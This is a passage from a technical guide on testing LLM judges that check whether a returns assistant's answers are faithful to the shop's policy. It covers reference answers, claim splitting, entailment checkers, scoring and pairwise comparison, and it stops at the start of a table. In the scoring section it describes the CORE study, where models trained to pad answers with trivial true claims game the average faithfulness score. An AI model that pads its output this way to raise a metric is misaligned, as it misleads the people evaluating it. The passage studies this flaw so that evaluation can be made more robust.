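Development teams often have a reference answer for each test question, and it seems sensible to give the judge both the reference and the source. Kumar and colleagues tried this on FRANK, a collection of news summaries, again using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. A human-written summary of each article served as the reference.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
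|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Showing the judge the article sharply reduced false alarms, but adding the reference brought most of them back. Precision rose from 0.544 to 0.739 with the article, then fell to 0.579 with both, losing 82% of the gain. Two more runs of the conditions with a reference gave nearly the same balanced accuracy.

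The likely reason is that a news article can be summarized well in many ways. If a summary correctly reports a fact that the reference omits, the judge flags it even though the article supports it. Comparing two short texts is also easier than searching an article, which may be why the judge seems to have relied on the reference even when it was also shown the article. Kumar and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and did not test it separately.

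On questions with a single correct answer, the result was the opposite. For HaluEval's short questions, balanced accuracy was 0.645 when the judge saw neither the source passage nor a reference, 0.852 with the passage and 0.919 with the reference alone. Adding the reference to the passage raised balanced accuracy by 0.051. The reference did better partly because a correct answer to such a question mostly repeats it and is easy to recognize. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the passage (85%).

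The returns assistant's answers are closer to news summaries, since many different answers to the shoe question are acceptable. Telling the judge to tolerate additions creates the opposite problem. In their prompt for comparing an answer with an expected one, Pawar and colleagues tell the judge to accept additional details as long as the core is not wrong. A judge given that instruction would probably pass answer B with all its invented details.

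### When the judge disagrees with the reference

An earlier study, *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), showed how much judges depend on what they can work out for themselves. It used 1,200 answers by six models to 200 questions, most of which were about business and finance. People graded each answer as correct or incorrect, with finance professionals grading the answers to the finance questions. Five of the models then graded the answers too. The table shows each judge's chance-corrected agreement with the human graders, separating the questions the judge had itself answered correctly from those it hadn't.

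| Judge | No reference, judge had been right | No reference, judge had been wrong | Human-written reference, judge had been right | Human-written reference, judge had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

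Without a reference, a judge's agreement with the graders was close to chance on questions the judge could not answer. With a correct reference, even the small Qwen model agreed with the graders more than GPT-4o did without one. These models are now old, and current ones could answer many more of the finance questions. But no model can answer questions about an unpublished returns policy from memory, so a judge that checks the returns assistant without seeing the policy is always in the same position as one that could not answer the question.

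Kumar and colleagues found that, on HaluEval's short questions, a blind judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. Seeing the question seems to have led the judge to produce its own answer and mark down anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

A reference answer helps a judge only if it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues edited some references to contain an error that changed the final answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average agreement with the human graders was 0.69 with the human-written references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the edited ones. The researchers also found accidental errors when they reviewed 40 reference answers written by GPT-4 in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark: 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Model-written references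 worked nearly as well as human-written ones once people had verified them, so a product team can save effort by having a model draft the references and people check them.

Krumdick and colleagues also saw judges notice a wrong reference and overrule it. That helps if the reference is a mistake, but a product team may need the judge to follow a text that conflicts with what the model learned. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones and instructing 13 judges to grade by the reference. If the new reference named the racing driver Lando Norris, for example, an answer that named Norris should have passed, but judges often marked such answers wrong.

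GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference was replaced with a random answer of the same type. Half of the test cases matched the reference, so guessing would have scored about 50%. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four collections. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on the science questions, while the version that reasons before answering lost 13.8. Larger models were not consistently better, but the results for GPT-5 and the reasoning version suggest that the problem is much smaller in newer models.

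Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Losses were smaller on facts that change quickly, probably because the models had weaker expectations about them. Models are also unlikely to have strong expectations about a shop's terms, so a judge will probably follow an unusual policy more readily than an absurd claim about chemistry. Lee and colleagues tested only question answering, so the shop should check this itself. It could change "30 days" to "45 days" in a copy of the policy and see whether the judge now fails answer A and passes an otherwise identical answer that gives 45 days.

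### How much of the source to show

Long sources cost more to process, and results on HaluEval's long documents suggest that judges also use them less well. Kumar and colleagues tried showing the judge only the three source sentences most similar to each claim, which requires splitting the answer into claims first. For 166 answers from RAGTruth, the selected sentences made up 11% of the source.

| What the judge saw | Recall | False alarms per error-free answer |
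|---|---|---|
| Full source | 0.927 | 3.36 |
| Closest 11% | 0.908 | 3.73 |
| The other 89% | 0.870 | Nearly three times as many as with the full source |
| Full source, with numbered sentences and a citation for each complaint | 0.922 | 2.88 |

The closest 11% of the source kept 98% of the recall, but the remaining 89%, without the most relevant sentences, kept 94% (third row). A judge flags claims it can't find support for, so it catches most of the real errors along with many sound claims. False alarms are a much better measure of the selected sentences' value, and they rose by about a tenth compared with the full source. That was enough for the selection to fail the criterion Kumar and colleagues had set in advance. Selecting sentences also didn't help with HaluEval's long summaries, where balanced accuracy fell from 0.692 to 0.680.

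Two other ways of preparing the source made things worse. When the judge had to paraphrase the source before judging those long summaries, balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the paraphrases were mostly accurate. In the RAGTruth test, Kumar and colleagues also gave the judge a list of which source sentences supported or conflicted with which claims. Recall rose to 0.979, but there were 5.5 times as many false alarms as with the full source.

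Numbering the sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms by 14% and lowered recall by half a point. This also fell short of its target, a reduction of at least 25%. The gain is modest and comes from a single run with one judge, but the change adds almost no overhead. The citation requirement may make the judge less likely to flag claims merely because they look unusual.

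### Revising answers on a blind judge's feedback

A false alarm does more harm when software acts on it. Some products return the judge's feedback to the generator and have it revise the answer. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, revised their own answers on the first task, and only Llama did so on the other two. Automatic checks scored the revised answers, so the judge's errors could not affect the scoring.

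The blind judge was missing a different input in each task. The first task used prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as length, format or particular words. The judge saw only the response, not the prompt or a list of the kinds of requirement. For short questions, it saw the question and the answer but not the source passage. For arithmetic, it saw the worked solution but not the problem. The table shows the share of requirements met or answers correct.

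| Task | Before | After blind judge's feedback | After informed judge's feedback | After "revise" with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 84% | 70% | 88% | 87% |
| Short questions | 77% | 73% | 78% | 74% |
| Arithmetic | 88% | 85% | 86% | 69% |

On the instruction task, the blind judge's feedback led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331 that they had already met. With no feedback, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and edits aimed at something else broke the other 146. On a subset of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round, 71% after two and 68% after three.

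A judge that doesn't see the task is an extreme case. The short questions are closer to an ordinary product, in which the judge sees the customer's question but not the policy. Answers to those questions got worse after feedback, but by about as much as when the model had to revise without any, so the feedback itself may not have caused the decline. On arithmetic, the loss after blind feedback was within the margin of error, and asking for a revision without giving feedback did the most harm.

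A later test was realistic and clearer. The judge saw the user's request without any of its requirements on length, format or wording, as if the developer had put them in separate instructions to the generator. The share of requirements met fell by 8 points, to 14 points below the result with no feedback. Many products keep their rules in such instructions, and a judge needs to see them too.

Giving the judge the missing material did not guarantee an improvement. In the instruction task, Gemini's informed feedback was not clearly better than an empty request to revise, and its small gain on short questions was within the margin of error. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, informed feedback improved all three tasks, by 7, 16 and 6 points. Its blind feedback again lowered all three, although the loss on arithmetic was within the margin of error. In the returns assistant, a blind judge might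 object to "30 days" as suspiciously specific, and the generator could then delete the figure the customer needed.

### Setting up the judge for the returns assistant

The judge should receive the customer's message, any rules the answer had to follow, and the exact policy text the generator received. Some claims in the answer, such as the number of days left, depend on the customer's message. The software should save all of this with each answer, because fetching the policy again later could return a newer version.

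A four-sentence policy should go to the judge whole. For a manual of several hundred pages, the passages the generator received are a natural choice, and a team that wants to cut further should keep the sentences around each selected one. Selection by similarity can easily miss an exception. If an answer promises that a customer can return sale shoes within 30 days, the closest sentence may be "We accept returns within 30 days of delivery", which seems to support it. The sentence that rules out sale items may be in another chapter. Rechecking flagged answers against the full source will clear up some false alarms, but it won't catch an answer that passed because the judge never saw the conflicting sentence.

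Reference answers are best kept for test questions with one acceptable answer. These include questions that the policy doesn't answer, which are an efficient way to make the product invent details. If the test question is whether the box contains a return label, the reference can be "The policy does not say." In one of their prompts, Valjakka and colleagues count any confident specific claim as a hallucination when the reference is "Unknown" or similar. For open questions, a reference can still help check that an answer covers the main points. That check should be a separate request to the judge, so that the reference can't interfere with the comparison against the policy.

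The judge can't support every verdict with a quotation, because a claim that is absent from the source has no sentence there to quote. Kumar and colleagues asked for citations only with complaints. For unsupported detail, it makes more sense to require them for approvals as well, so that the judge can't pass a claim just because it sounds right. The rules could be as follows, though this version needs testing.

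| Verdict | What the judge must quote from the policy or message |
|---|---|
| Supported | The words that support the claim |
| Contradicted | The words that conflict with it |
| Overstated | The weaker statement, including its hedge or condition |
| Absent | Nothing |
| Harmless | Nothing |

The judge should also quote the claim each time. Ordinary software can then check that every quotation appears word for word in the text it is supposed to come from, and request another verdict if one doesn't. A real quotation can still fail to support the claim. For example, a judge could quote "We usually issue refunds within 10 days" and mark the promise of a refund within 10 days as supported. A person reviewing the verdict would see both sentences side by side and could spot the missing "usually" in seconds.

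## Checking an answer claim by claim

A judge can quote the policy for each claim only after the answer is divided into claims. Whole sentences are often too large because they contain more than one claim. If answer B includes the sentence "We refund your card within 10 days", no single label fits, because the timing overstates the policy and the policy doesn't mention the card. Most systems therefore use a language model as a splitter to list the claims before the judge checks them.

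Smaller units also make a lone error easier to catch. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a system that breaks a text into parts and has several models check each part. Hobbs and Hinson compared it with one of those models checking whole news summaries against the articles. Of 57 summaries with unsupported content, the full system caught 33 and the single model caught 21. The system gave the right verdict on 15 summaries that the single model got wrong, and in eight of these the difference came from checking one sentence at a time. Hobbs and Hinson own the company that sells the system, and 57 summaries is a small sample.

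### From FActScore to Claimify

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) provided the model for later claim-by-claim checks. It splits a generated biography into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) rewrites each fact to make sense on its own, then searches Google for evidence. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), FActScore's extraction method works only for biographies. VeriScore (2024) skips unverifiable statements, which are common in ordinary answers.

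Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, introduced Claimify, a splitter from Microsoft Research. It takes a question and an answer and processes the answer sentence by sentence in three stages:

1. **Selection.** A language model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable, and drops or trims it if not.
2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for words or grammar with more than one possible reading. If the question and the nearby sentences don't settle the meaning, Claimify excludes the whole sentence.
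3. **Decomposition.** The model splits what remains into claims that make sense alone, and puts any context it had to infer in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other splitters on answers from Microsoft Copilot, running all four on GPT-4o. GPT-4o also did most of the scoring, and people checked samples of its scores.

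| Splitter | Claims produced | Claims that follow from the answer | Verifiable details captured | Unverifiable details kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

The judge never checks a detail that the splitter leaves out. VeriScore extracts accurate claims but misses nearly half of the verifiable details, and even Claimify misses about one in eight.

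A product team should change two of Claimify's rules. A selection step may discard an instruction such as "Attach the return label from the box" as unverifiable, but the customer learns from it that the box contains a label. The procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) includes a step that adds such presuppositions to the claims. The second change is to have the software flag ambiguous sentences for a person to read. If the assistant writes "It will arrive within 10 days" and "it" could mean the refund or the label, the customer may rely on either reading.

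Later splitters keep most of this design. The one in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses a single response to reason through selection, context, the relationships within the sentence, and the split.

### Restoring context without changing the claim

Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, give the example of a sentence with two facts about Albert Einstein joined by "and": his publication of special relativity in 1905 and his Nobel Prize in 1921. A simple split at "and" leaves the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which a judge can't check without knowing who "he" is. Their software finds the pronoun and puts the name back. It also measures how many names, dates and numbers survive the split:

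EPR(S, C) = |E(S) ∩ (E(c₁) ∪ … ∪ E(cₖ))| / |E(S)|

Here S is the sentence, C is the list of claims c₁ to cₖ, and E(·) is the set of names, dates and numbers in a text. The Einstein sentence scores a perfect 1 even before the repair, because the other claim still includes his name. The software therefore needs a separate check for pronouns.

The formula also ignores words like "usually". Some splitters are designed to remove them. For example, *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) prompts the model to leave out hedges. Suppose the assistant correctly writes that refunds usually take up to 10 days. A splitter with that instruction could turn this into "Refunds take up to 10 days", and the judge would then count the splitter's error against the generator. The shop's splitter should keep every hedge and condition.

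A splitter can also hide an error by correcting a wrong statement as it rewords it. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by having the splitter copy claims word for word, though a copied claim may still contain an "it" with no clear referent. One possible compromise, based on Claimify's brackets, is to have the splitter copy the answer's words and add missing context only in brackets. Ordinary software can then confirm that everything outside the brackets appears in the answer.

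Splitting too finely causes other errors. "If the shoes are unused, you can return them within 30 days" could become "The shoes are unused" and "You can return the shoes within 30 days". The assistant never made the first claim, and the second has lost its condition. The method in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) checks each small fact again with the full claim in view, which should help here.

With a good prompt, a model can split a response into claims with few errors. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had split from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and 13 (3.2%) needed surrounding text to make sense.

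### How much the number of claims varies

In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026), six models listed the factual claims in the same Arabic news articles. GPT-4o listed 22.4 claims per article on average and Gemma-27b listed 14.0, while the other four models averaged just under 16. GPT-4o's counts also varied the most, from 9 to 72 claims per article. These counts come from source articles, so the spread may differ for short product answers.

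The prompt matters at least as much as the model. Metropolitansky and Larson used GPT-4o throughout, and DnD still produced nearly four times as many claims as VeriScore.

Splitting the same answer into claims differently can change its score. In answer B, the policy supports three claims out of seven, or 43%. A finer splitter could divide "returns within 30 days of delivery" into three claims: the shop accepts returns, the limit is 30 days, and the period starts on delivery. The score would then be five out of nine, or 56%. A team comparing two versions of its generator has to use the same splitter model and prompt for both, and should rescore old answers whenever it changes either.

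### When a small model can do the checking

Once the claims are listed, an entailment model can check them, because the only task left is to test whether each claim follows from the source. The model takes the source and a claim and returns a yes or no, or a probability. The best-known family is MiniCheck, from Tang and colleagues (2024). These models are much smaller and cheaper than a general LLM and can run on a company's own hardware.

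Small checking models do about as well as older LLMs on simple material. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a small MiniCheck model was right on 83.1% of about 3,000 claims from biographies, compared with 84.3% for GPT-4o. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a model with a billion parameters to write a short rationale before its verdict. Its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 78.1%, compared with 77.4% for the largest MiniCheck and 75.9% for GPT-4o. Without the rationale, the same model scored 57.5%.

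Hobbs and Hinson's more recent figures show that similar overall scores can hide differences. They used 2,992 claims from LLM-AggreFact to test a frontier LLM and two cheap commercial models that answer closed questions with a probability.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Cheap model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
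| Frontier LLM | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The cheap models come within two points of the frontier LLM on balanced accuracy but miss a third of the unsupported claims, compared with a fifth for the LLM. Part of this gap may come from Hobbs and Hinson's cutoff, which counted any probability of 0.5 or more as "supported". A team that cares most about invented details could raise the cutoff and accept more false alarms.

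Small models do much worse on specialized material. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a system that splits comments from scientific peer reviews into claims and checks them against the paper under review. The system's score is the chance that it ranks a faulty comment above a sound one, so guessing would score 50%. Using MiniCheck as the checker lowered the score from 63.0% to 54.0%. MiniCheck scored 59.5% when it read each comment whole, so splitting doesn't help every checker.

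A larger judge model isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 of 300 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family was right on 156. The larger judge answered "not enough information" 151 times, compared with 93 for the smaller one.

A small model is a reasonable choice when claims are short, the source is ordinary prose and a single passage settles each claim. It handles the missing "usually" poorly because it returns only "supported" or "not supported" and can't apply the shop's "overstated" label. Rao and colleagues also found that their model tended to accept claims that reuse the source's phrases, as "within 10 days" does.

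A team can also combine the two kinds of checker. When both cheap models in Hobbs and Hinson's system rated a claim as supported with high confidence, the system accepted it without calling the LLM. This settled 20% of the 29,320 claims in the full test, and 98.7% of those verdicts were correct. The saving was modest because Hobbs and Hinson had tuned the system for accuracy.

### Turning verdicts into a score

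The usual score is the share of claims that the source supports. Answer B scores 3/7, or 43%, if the judge marks the 10-day promise as overstated, or 4/7, or 57%, if the shop accepts the missing "usually". *TriQua* (2026) allows partial credit by separating the core of a claim from its qualifiers. Under such a scheme, the answer would earn credit for "the shop issues refunds" and lose some for "within 10 days".

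An average score can hide a serious error in a long answer. A medical summary with 39 supported claims and one invented dosage scores 97.5%, but a patient who follows it could be harmed.

Padding is also an easy way to raise an average. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They trained models to write obvious or repetitive statements, and these models scored over 80% while conveying almost no information. Adding 13 easy true claims to answer B, such as rewordings of the 30-day rule, would raise its score from 43% to 80% without fixing any of its four faults.

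There are two simple alternatives. One is to fail an answer if any claim is unsupported, as the shop's rubric and *EvoTrustRAG* do. The other is to add up penalties for the unsupported claims according to their severity. The table's penalties, 10 points for a severe fault and 1 for a minor one, are only illustrative.

| Answer | Average | Any unsupported claim fails | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
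| Answer A | 100% | Pass | 0 |
| Answer A plus the 95% approval rate | 75% | Fail | 1 |
| Answer B | 43% | Fail | 31 |
| Answer B plus 13 easy true claims | 80% | Fail | 31 |
| Medical summary with one invented dosage in 40 claims | 97.5% | Fail | 10 |

The average ranks the medical summary well above the answer with the harmless approval rate, and only the penalty points put them in a sensible order. Padding changes neither the pass-or-fail result nor the penalty, but dividing the penalty by the number of claims would let padding affect it.

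Jiang and colleagues' own remedy is to choose which claims count. Each claim i gets a weight wᵢ, and the software sets xᵢ to 1 if it keeps the claim and 0 if it drops it:

maximize Σ wᵢxᵢ, subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i implies claim j or the reverse

Two claims can't both count if one follows from the other, which removes repetition. Another condition excludes most claims that the splitter got wrong. Each claim's weight is −log P(claim | bland facts), where the bland facts are statements that would be true of any subject, such as "this is a person". An obvious claim has a probability near 1, so its weight is near zero.

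These weights measure how informative a claim is, not how much harm it could do. The 95% approval rate, for example, is quite informative but minor under the shop's rubric. Jiang and colleagues accept that users may need other weights, and the shop should base its own on the rubric's severity rules.

When any unsupported claim fails the whole answer, the judge's own mistakes also accumulate. Cheap model A wrongly rejected 10.5% of supported claims. At that rate, if its errors were independent, a faultless answer with three claims would fail 28% of the time, and one with 40 would almost always fail. The benchmark's claims are probably harder to judge than those about a four-sentence policy. Still, a team with long answers will need a second check of each flag before it can use the strict rule.

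### Details that are hard to verify

Some claims remain difficult even when the judge has the right source and a clean list.

A judge can wrongly reject a fair paraphrase or wrongly accept one that changes the meaning. Hobbs and Hinson's combined system accepted only 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, while cheap model A accepted 88%. They had AI agents read a sample of the errors, and most of the system's own mistakes came from strictness, such as rejecting a fair paraphrase or a claim with a trivial detail missing from the source. A looser judge might accept "You have a month to send them back" as a paraphrase of "within 30 days", but a month can have 31 days, and a customer who returns the items on day 31 would lose the refund.

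Other claims are supported only by several passages together. For example, "You can return the shoes until June 14" is correct if the order record gives May 15 as the delivery date and the policy allows returns for 30 days. Rao and colleagues list failure to combine evidence among their model's main errors on LLM-AggreFact. For such claims, the judge should quote every passage it relied on and explain how they support the claim together.

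Small models are particularly weak at checking calculated values. Rao and colleagues turned grade-school math problems into 2,634 claims, half with the right result and half with a plausible wrong one. The largest MiniCheck model judged 51.3% of them correctly, which is about chance. Training on extra examples of this kind and on scientific claims raised a small model's accuracy to 61.0%. Current large models can do the arithmetic easily, so a team can send them claims that involve totals or differences.

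Comparing the digits in a claim with those in the source is a poor way to check numbers. Hobbs and Hinson's system had a rule that did this, and it rejected 107 supported claims while catching 29 unsupported ones. Such a rule can go wrong when units are converted. If the shop's return service takes parcels up to 5 kilograms, the rule would reject "up to 11 pounds", which is right, and accept "up to 5 pounds", which is wrong. It is safer to have the judge write out the conversion or sum and have ordinary software recompute it.

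A number in a table has little meaning without its row and column headings. If a table lists return fees of €4.90 for Austria and €7.90 for France, an answer that tells French customers the fee is €4.90 is wrong, but the judge could still find that figure in the source and quote it. Software that converts tables to plain text can make such errors harder to catch by separating figures from their headings, so each row should reach the judge as a complete statement, such as "Return fee for France: €7.90".

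The closest evidence on tables is indirect and comes from finance, where reports contain many of them. In *FISCAL* (2025), the largest MiniCheck model correctly judged 69.2% of claims about financial documents, and training on artificial financial examples raised this to 75.6%. The test doesn't separate figures in tables from those in text.

Sometimes the supporting passage exists but the search step didn't find it. Metropolitansky and Larson count a claim as unsupported when the search returns nothing, and a judge in a product will do much the same. If the shop's manual mentions the return label on a page that the search missed, the judge will mark the label as absent. The flag is correct, because the generator had no basis for the claim, but the search step may also need fixing. Staff can check whether the search missed a passage by searching the manual again with the claim as the query.

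### Mental-health replies without a source

Many products give advice without retrieving any document, so the judge has no source to quote. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in mental-health chatbots in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*. Panels that included clinicians, patients and caregivers labeled 4,418 replies and found hallucinations in 87, about 2%. In one illustration, a chatbot recommends "Anxiolyze-500", a drug that doesn't exist, and says that over 80% of psychiatrists prefer it.

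The LLM judges saw only the user's message and the reply. GPT-4o-mini found 9.3% of the hallucinations, o3 found 7.6% and GPT-5 found 15.4%. Newer models may do better. An automatic search for a better prompt raised another judge's recall only from 28% to 33%.

Asking the LLM narrower questions and training a classifier on human labels helped much more. Hussain and colleagues had an LLM score each reply on points such as whether it contradicted itself, whether its names looked invented, how much it hedged and whether its tone was professional. A conventional classifier trained on these scores and the human labels found 67.3% of the hallucinations. The score for invented names was by itself more useful than the LLM's overall hallucination score.

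However, a classifier that used no LLM, only features such as length, punctuation and hedging words, found 64.4%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from learning what faulty replies look like, which doesn't require checking any facts. A classifier that works this way might miss an invented drug in a reply with an ordinary style.

The classifier's precision of 77% also depends on how many of the tested replies were faulty. If 2% were, that precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 99%. The reported accuracy is 75%, so roughly half the test sample must have been faulty. On such a sample, these figures mean that the classifier flags about one sound reply in five. If it did the same on real traffic with 2% of replies faulty, only about 6% of its flags would be right. For claims about drugs or treatments, it seems better to have the judge check each claim against a supplied clinical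 guideline, though Hussain and colleagues did not test this.

### Sources that are wrong or copy one another

A judge that checks claims against a source can still approve a false claim if the source is wrong. Several sources help only if they are independent, and many aren't. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) linked 18.9% of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy from another outlet, often because both outlets had used the same agency story or had the same owner.

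They then tested whether judges treat copies as extra evidence. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, presented them in reports from invented news outlets and asked four judges whether each claim was true. The table shows the share of false claims that each judge accepted.

| Judge | One report | Three identical reprints | Three reports in different words | Three reprints with a note that they share one source |
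|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| phi4 (14B) | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Three reprints contain no more information than one report, but they raised Llama's acceptance from 0.06 to 0.71. With ten reprints, acceptance was lower, at 0.44. When all three reprints came from the same outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims.

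Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for where each report came from only when the prompt included that information. It accepted no false claims with the note, and 1% with a table listing each report's original source. Without either, it accepted 76% of the false claims when the reports were identical reprints and all of them when the reports were worded differently. With a note that the differently worded reports were rewrites of one story, it still accepted 36%.

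The judges accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. They had no knowledge of these people, so they had to rely on the reports.

Removing copied reports before the judge sees them works better than relying on the judge to notice the copying. In a test with 15,084 real articles carrying inserted claims, Metales and colleagues showed the judge only one report from each group of copies. The share of copied lies that phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9%, and its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 points. Llama's acceptance of copied lies fell about as much, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points. Software that compares wording missed every copy that an LLM had rewritten, so the researchers added a test of whether a later report names anyone or anything new.

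For the returns assistant, copied text is most likely to come from the shop's own help pages. Suppose three of them still give last year's limit of 45 days, but the current policy allows 30. A judge that accepts whichever limit appears on the most pages would approve 45 days. Asking the judge to notice the conflict may not be enough. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, the 9-billion-parameter judge was right on only 7 of 45 claims with conflicting evidence. The software should label each passage with its origin and date, and the judge's instructions should state that the current policy takes precedence. If the policy is wrong, an answer that repeats it will pass every faithfulness check, and only someone who knows the shop's actual terms can catch the error.

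## What comparing two answers can and cannot show

A claim-by-claim check shows whether one answer is faithful. A team that has rewritten the generator's instructions also wants to know whether the new version is better than the old one. Many teams use pairwise judging to find out. They run both versions on the same questions and report the win rate, the share of pairs the new version wins.

### Why teams compare answers

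A comparison can reveal differences that separate scores miss. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to real users' questions from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. In a test on 7,000 pairs, both answers got the same score 59.8% of the time. When GPT-5 compared the two answers side by side, with ties allowed, it called a tie in only 3.9% of pairs.

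Most of the extra decisions were right. In 3,662 pairs the scores had tied although the reference labels favored one answer. The side-by-side judge picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Landesberg also measured how much a product would gain by showing users whichever answer the judge prefers:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best picks − quality of random picks)

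Recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2% when judges compared answers instead of scoring them. But the test included 500 easy pairs that inflated these figures, and the labels measured overall quality, not faithfulness.

Different judges also agree more about which system is better when they compare answers. A judge that scores answers one at a time may be harsh on one system's style and lenient on another's, and Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, showed that adding test questions can't remove this effect. With one judge and unlimited questions, the reliability of the results approaches

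σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge))

Here σ²(system) is the variance in scores that comes from differences between the systems, and σ²(system × judge) is the variance that comes from judges favoring particular systems. A limit of 1 would mean that the choice of judge makes no difference. For pointwise scores by six current judges, the limit was between 0.80 and 0.93 on four sets of questions. For pairwise verdicts it was 0.986, so a single judge was enough. But judges can agree and still be wrong, because they may all favor the version with more invented detail.

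### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate shows which version is ahead but not how good either version is. The usual way of turning comparisons into scores, the Bradley–Terry model, makes this clear. It gives each system i a strength θᵢ, and the probability that system i beats system j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

The win rate depends only on the difference between the two strengths. A win rate of 58% corresponds to a difference of 0.32, and it stays at 58% if both strengths increase by the same amount. The new version could invent details in 1% of its answers or in 60% and still win 58% of its comparisons. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) therefore warn that a ranking of this kind does not detect "collective incompetence".

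A judge that only compares two answers can't report that both contain unsupported claims. Suppose the old version of a returns assistant tells a customer that a return label is in the box, and the new version promises a refund to the customer's card. The policy supports neither claim, but a judge that must choose will pick one answer, and the team will record a win. If the judge can call a tie, the result still won't show that both answers fail.

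The verdict also doesn't show why the judge preferred one answer. Suppose answer A keeps to the policy, while answer B covers more of what the customer wants to know but includes unsupported claims. A judge that picks B may have missed those claims, or it may have detected them and given more weight to the extra coverage. The verdict is the same either way. The team can instruct the judge to put faithfulness first, but judges sometimes fail to apply that instruction.

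### Judging by several criteria in order

Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, tested how well judges do this. Their benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, contains 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries, each with its source text. The judge has to apply four criteria in a fixed order:

1. **Refusal.** If one answer declines to answer the question, the judge should prefer it only if the source lacks the information.
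2. **Faithfulness.** If both answers have substance, the judge should prefer the one that the source supports.
3. **Completeness.** If both are equally faithful, the judge should prefer the more thorough one.
4. **Conciseness.** If both are equally complete, the judge should prefer the one without extra material.

This order would suit the returns shop, where a helpful answer is no use if part of it is made up.

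The pairs form eight groups of about 250. Some contain answers that people had already rated or marked for errors. In others, a language model wrote the worse answer, for example by inventing facts or leaving out part of a good answer. Each judge compares every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and gets credit only if it picks the right answer both times. A judge that guesses at random will get credit for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first answer will score zero.

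The table gives results for three general models and for MiniCheck-7B, a small entailment model. MiniCheck rated each answer separately, and its choice was the one with the higher probability of being supported.

| Test | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | MiniCheck-7B |
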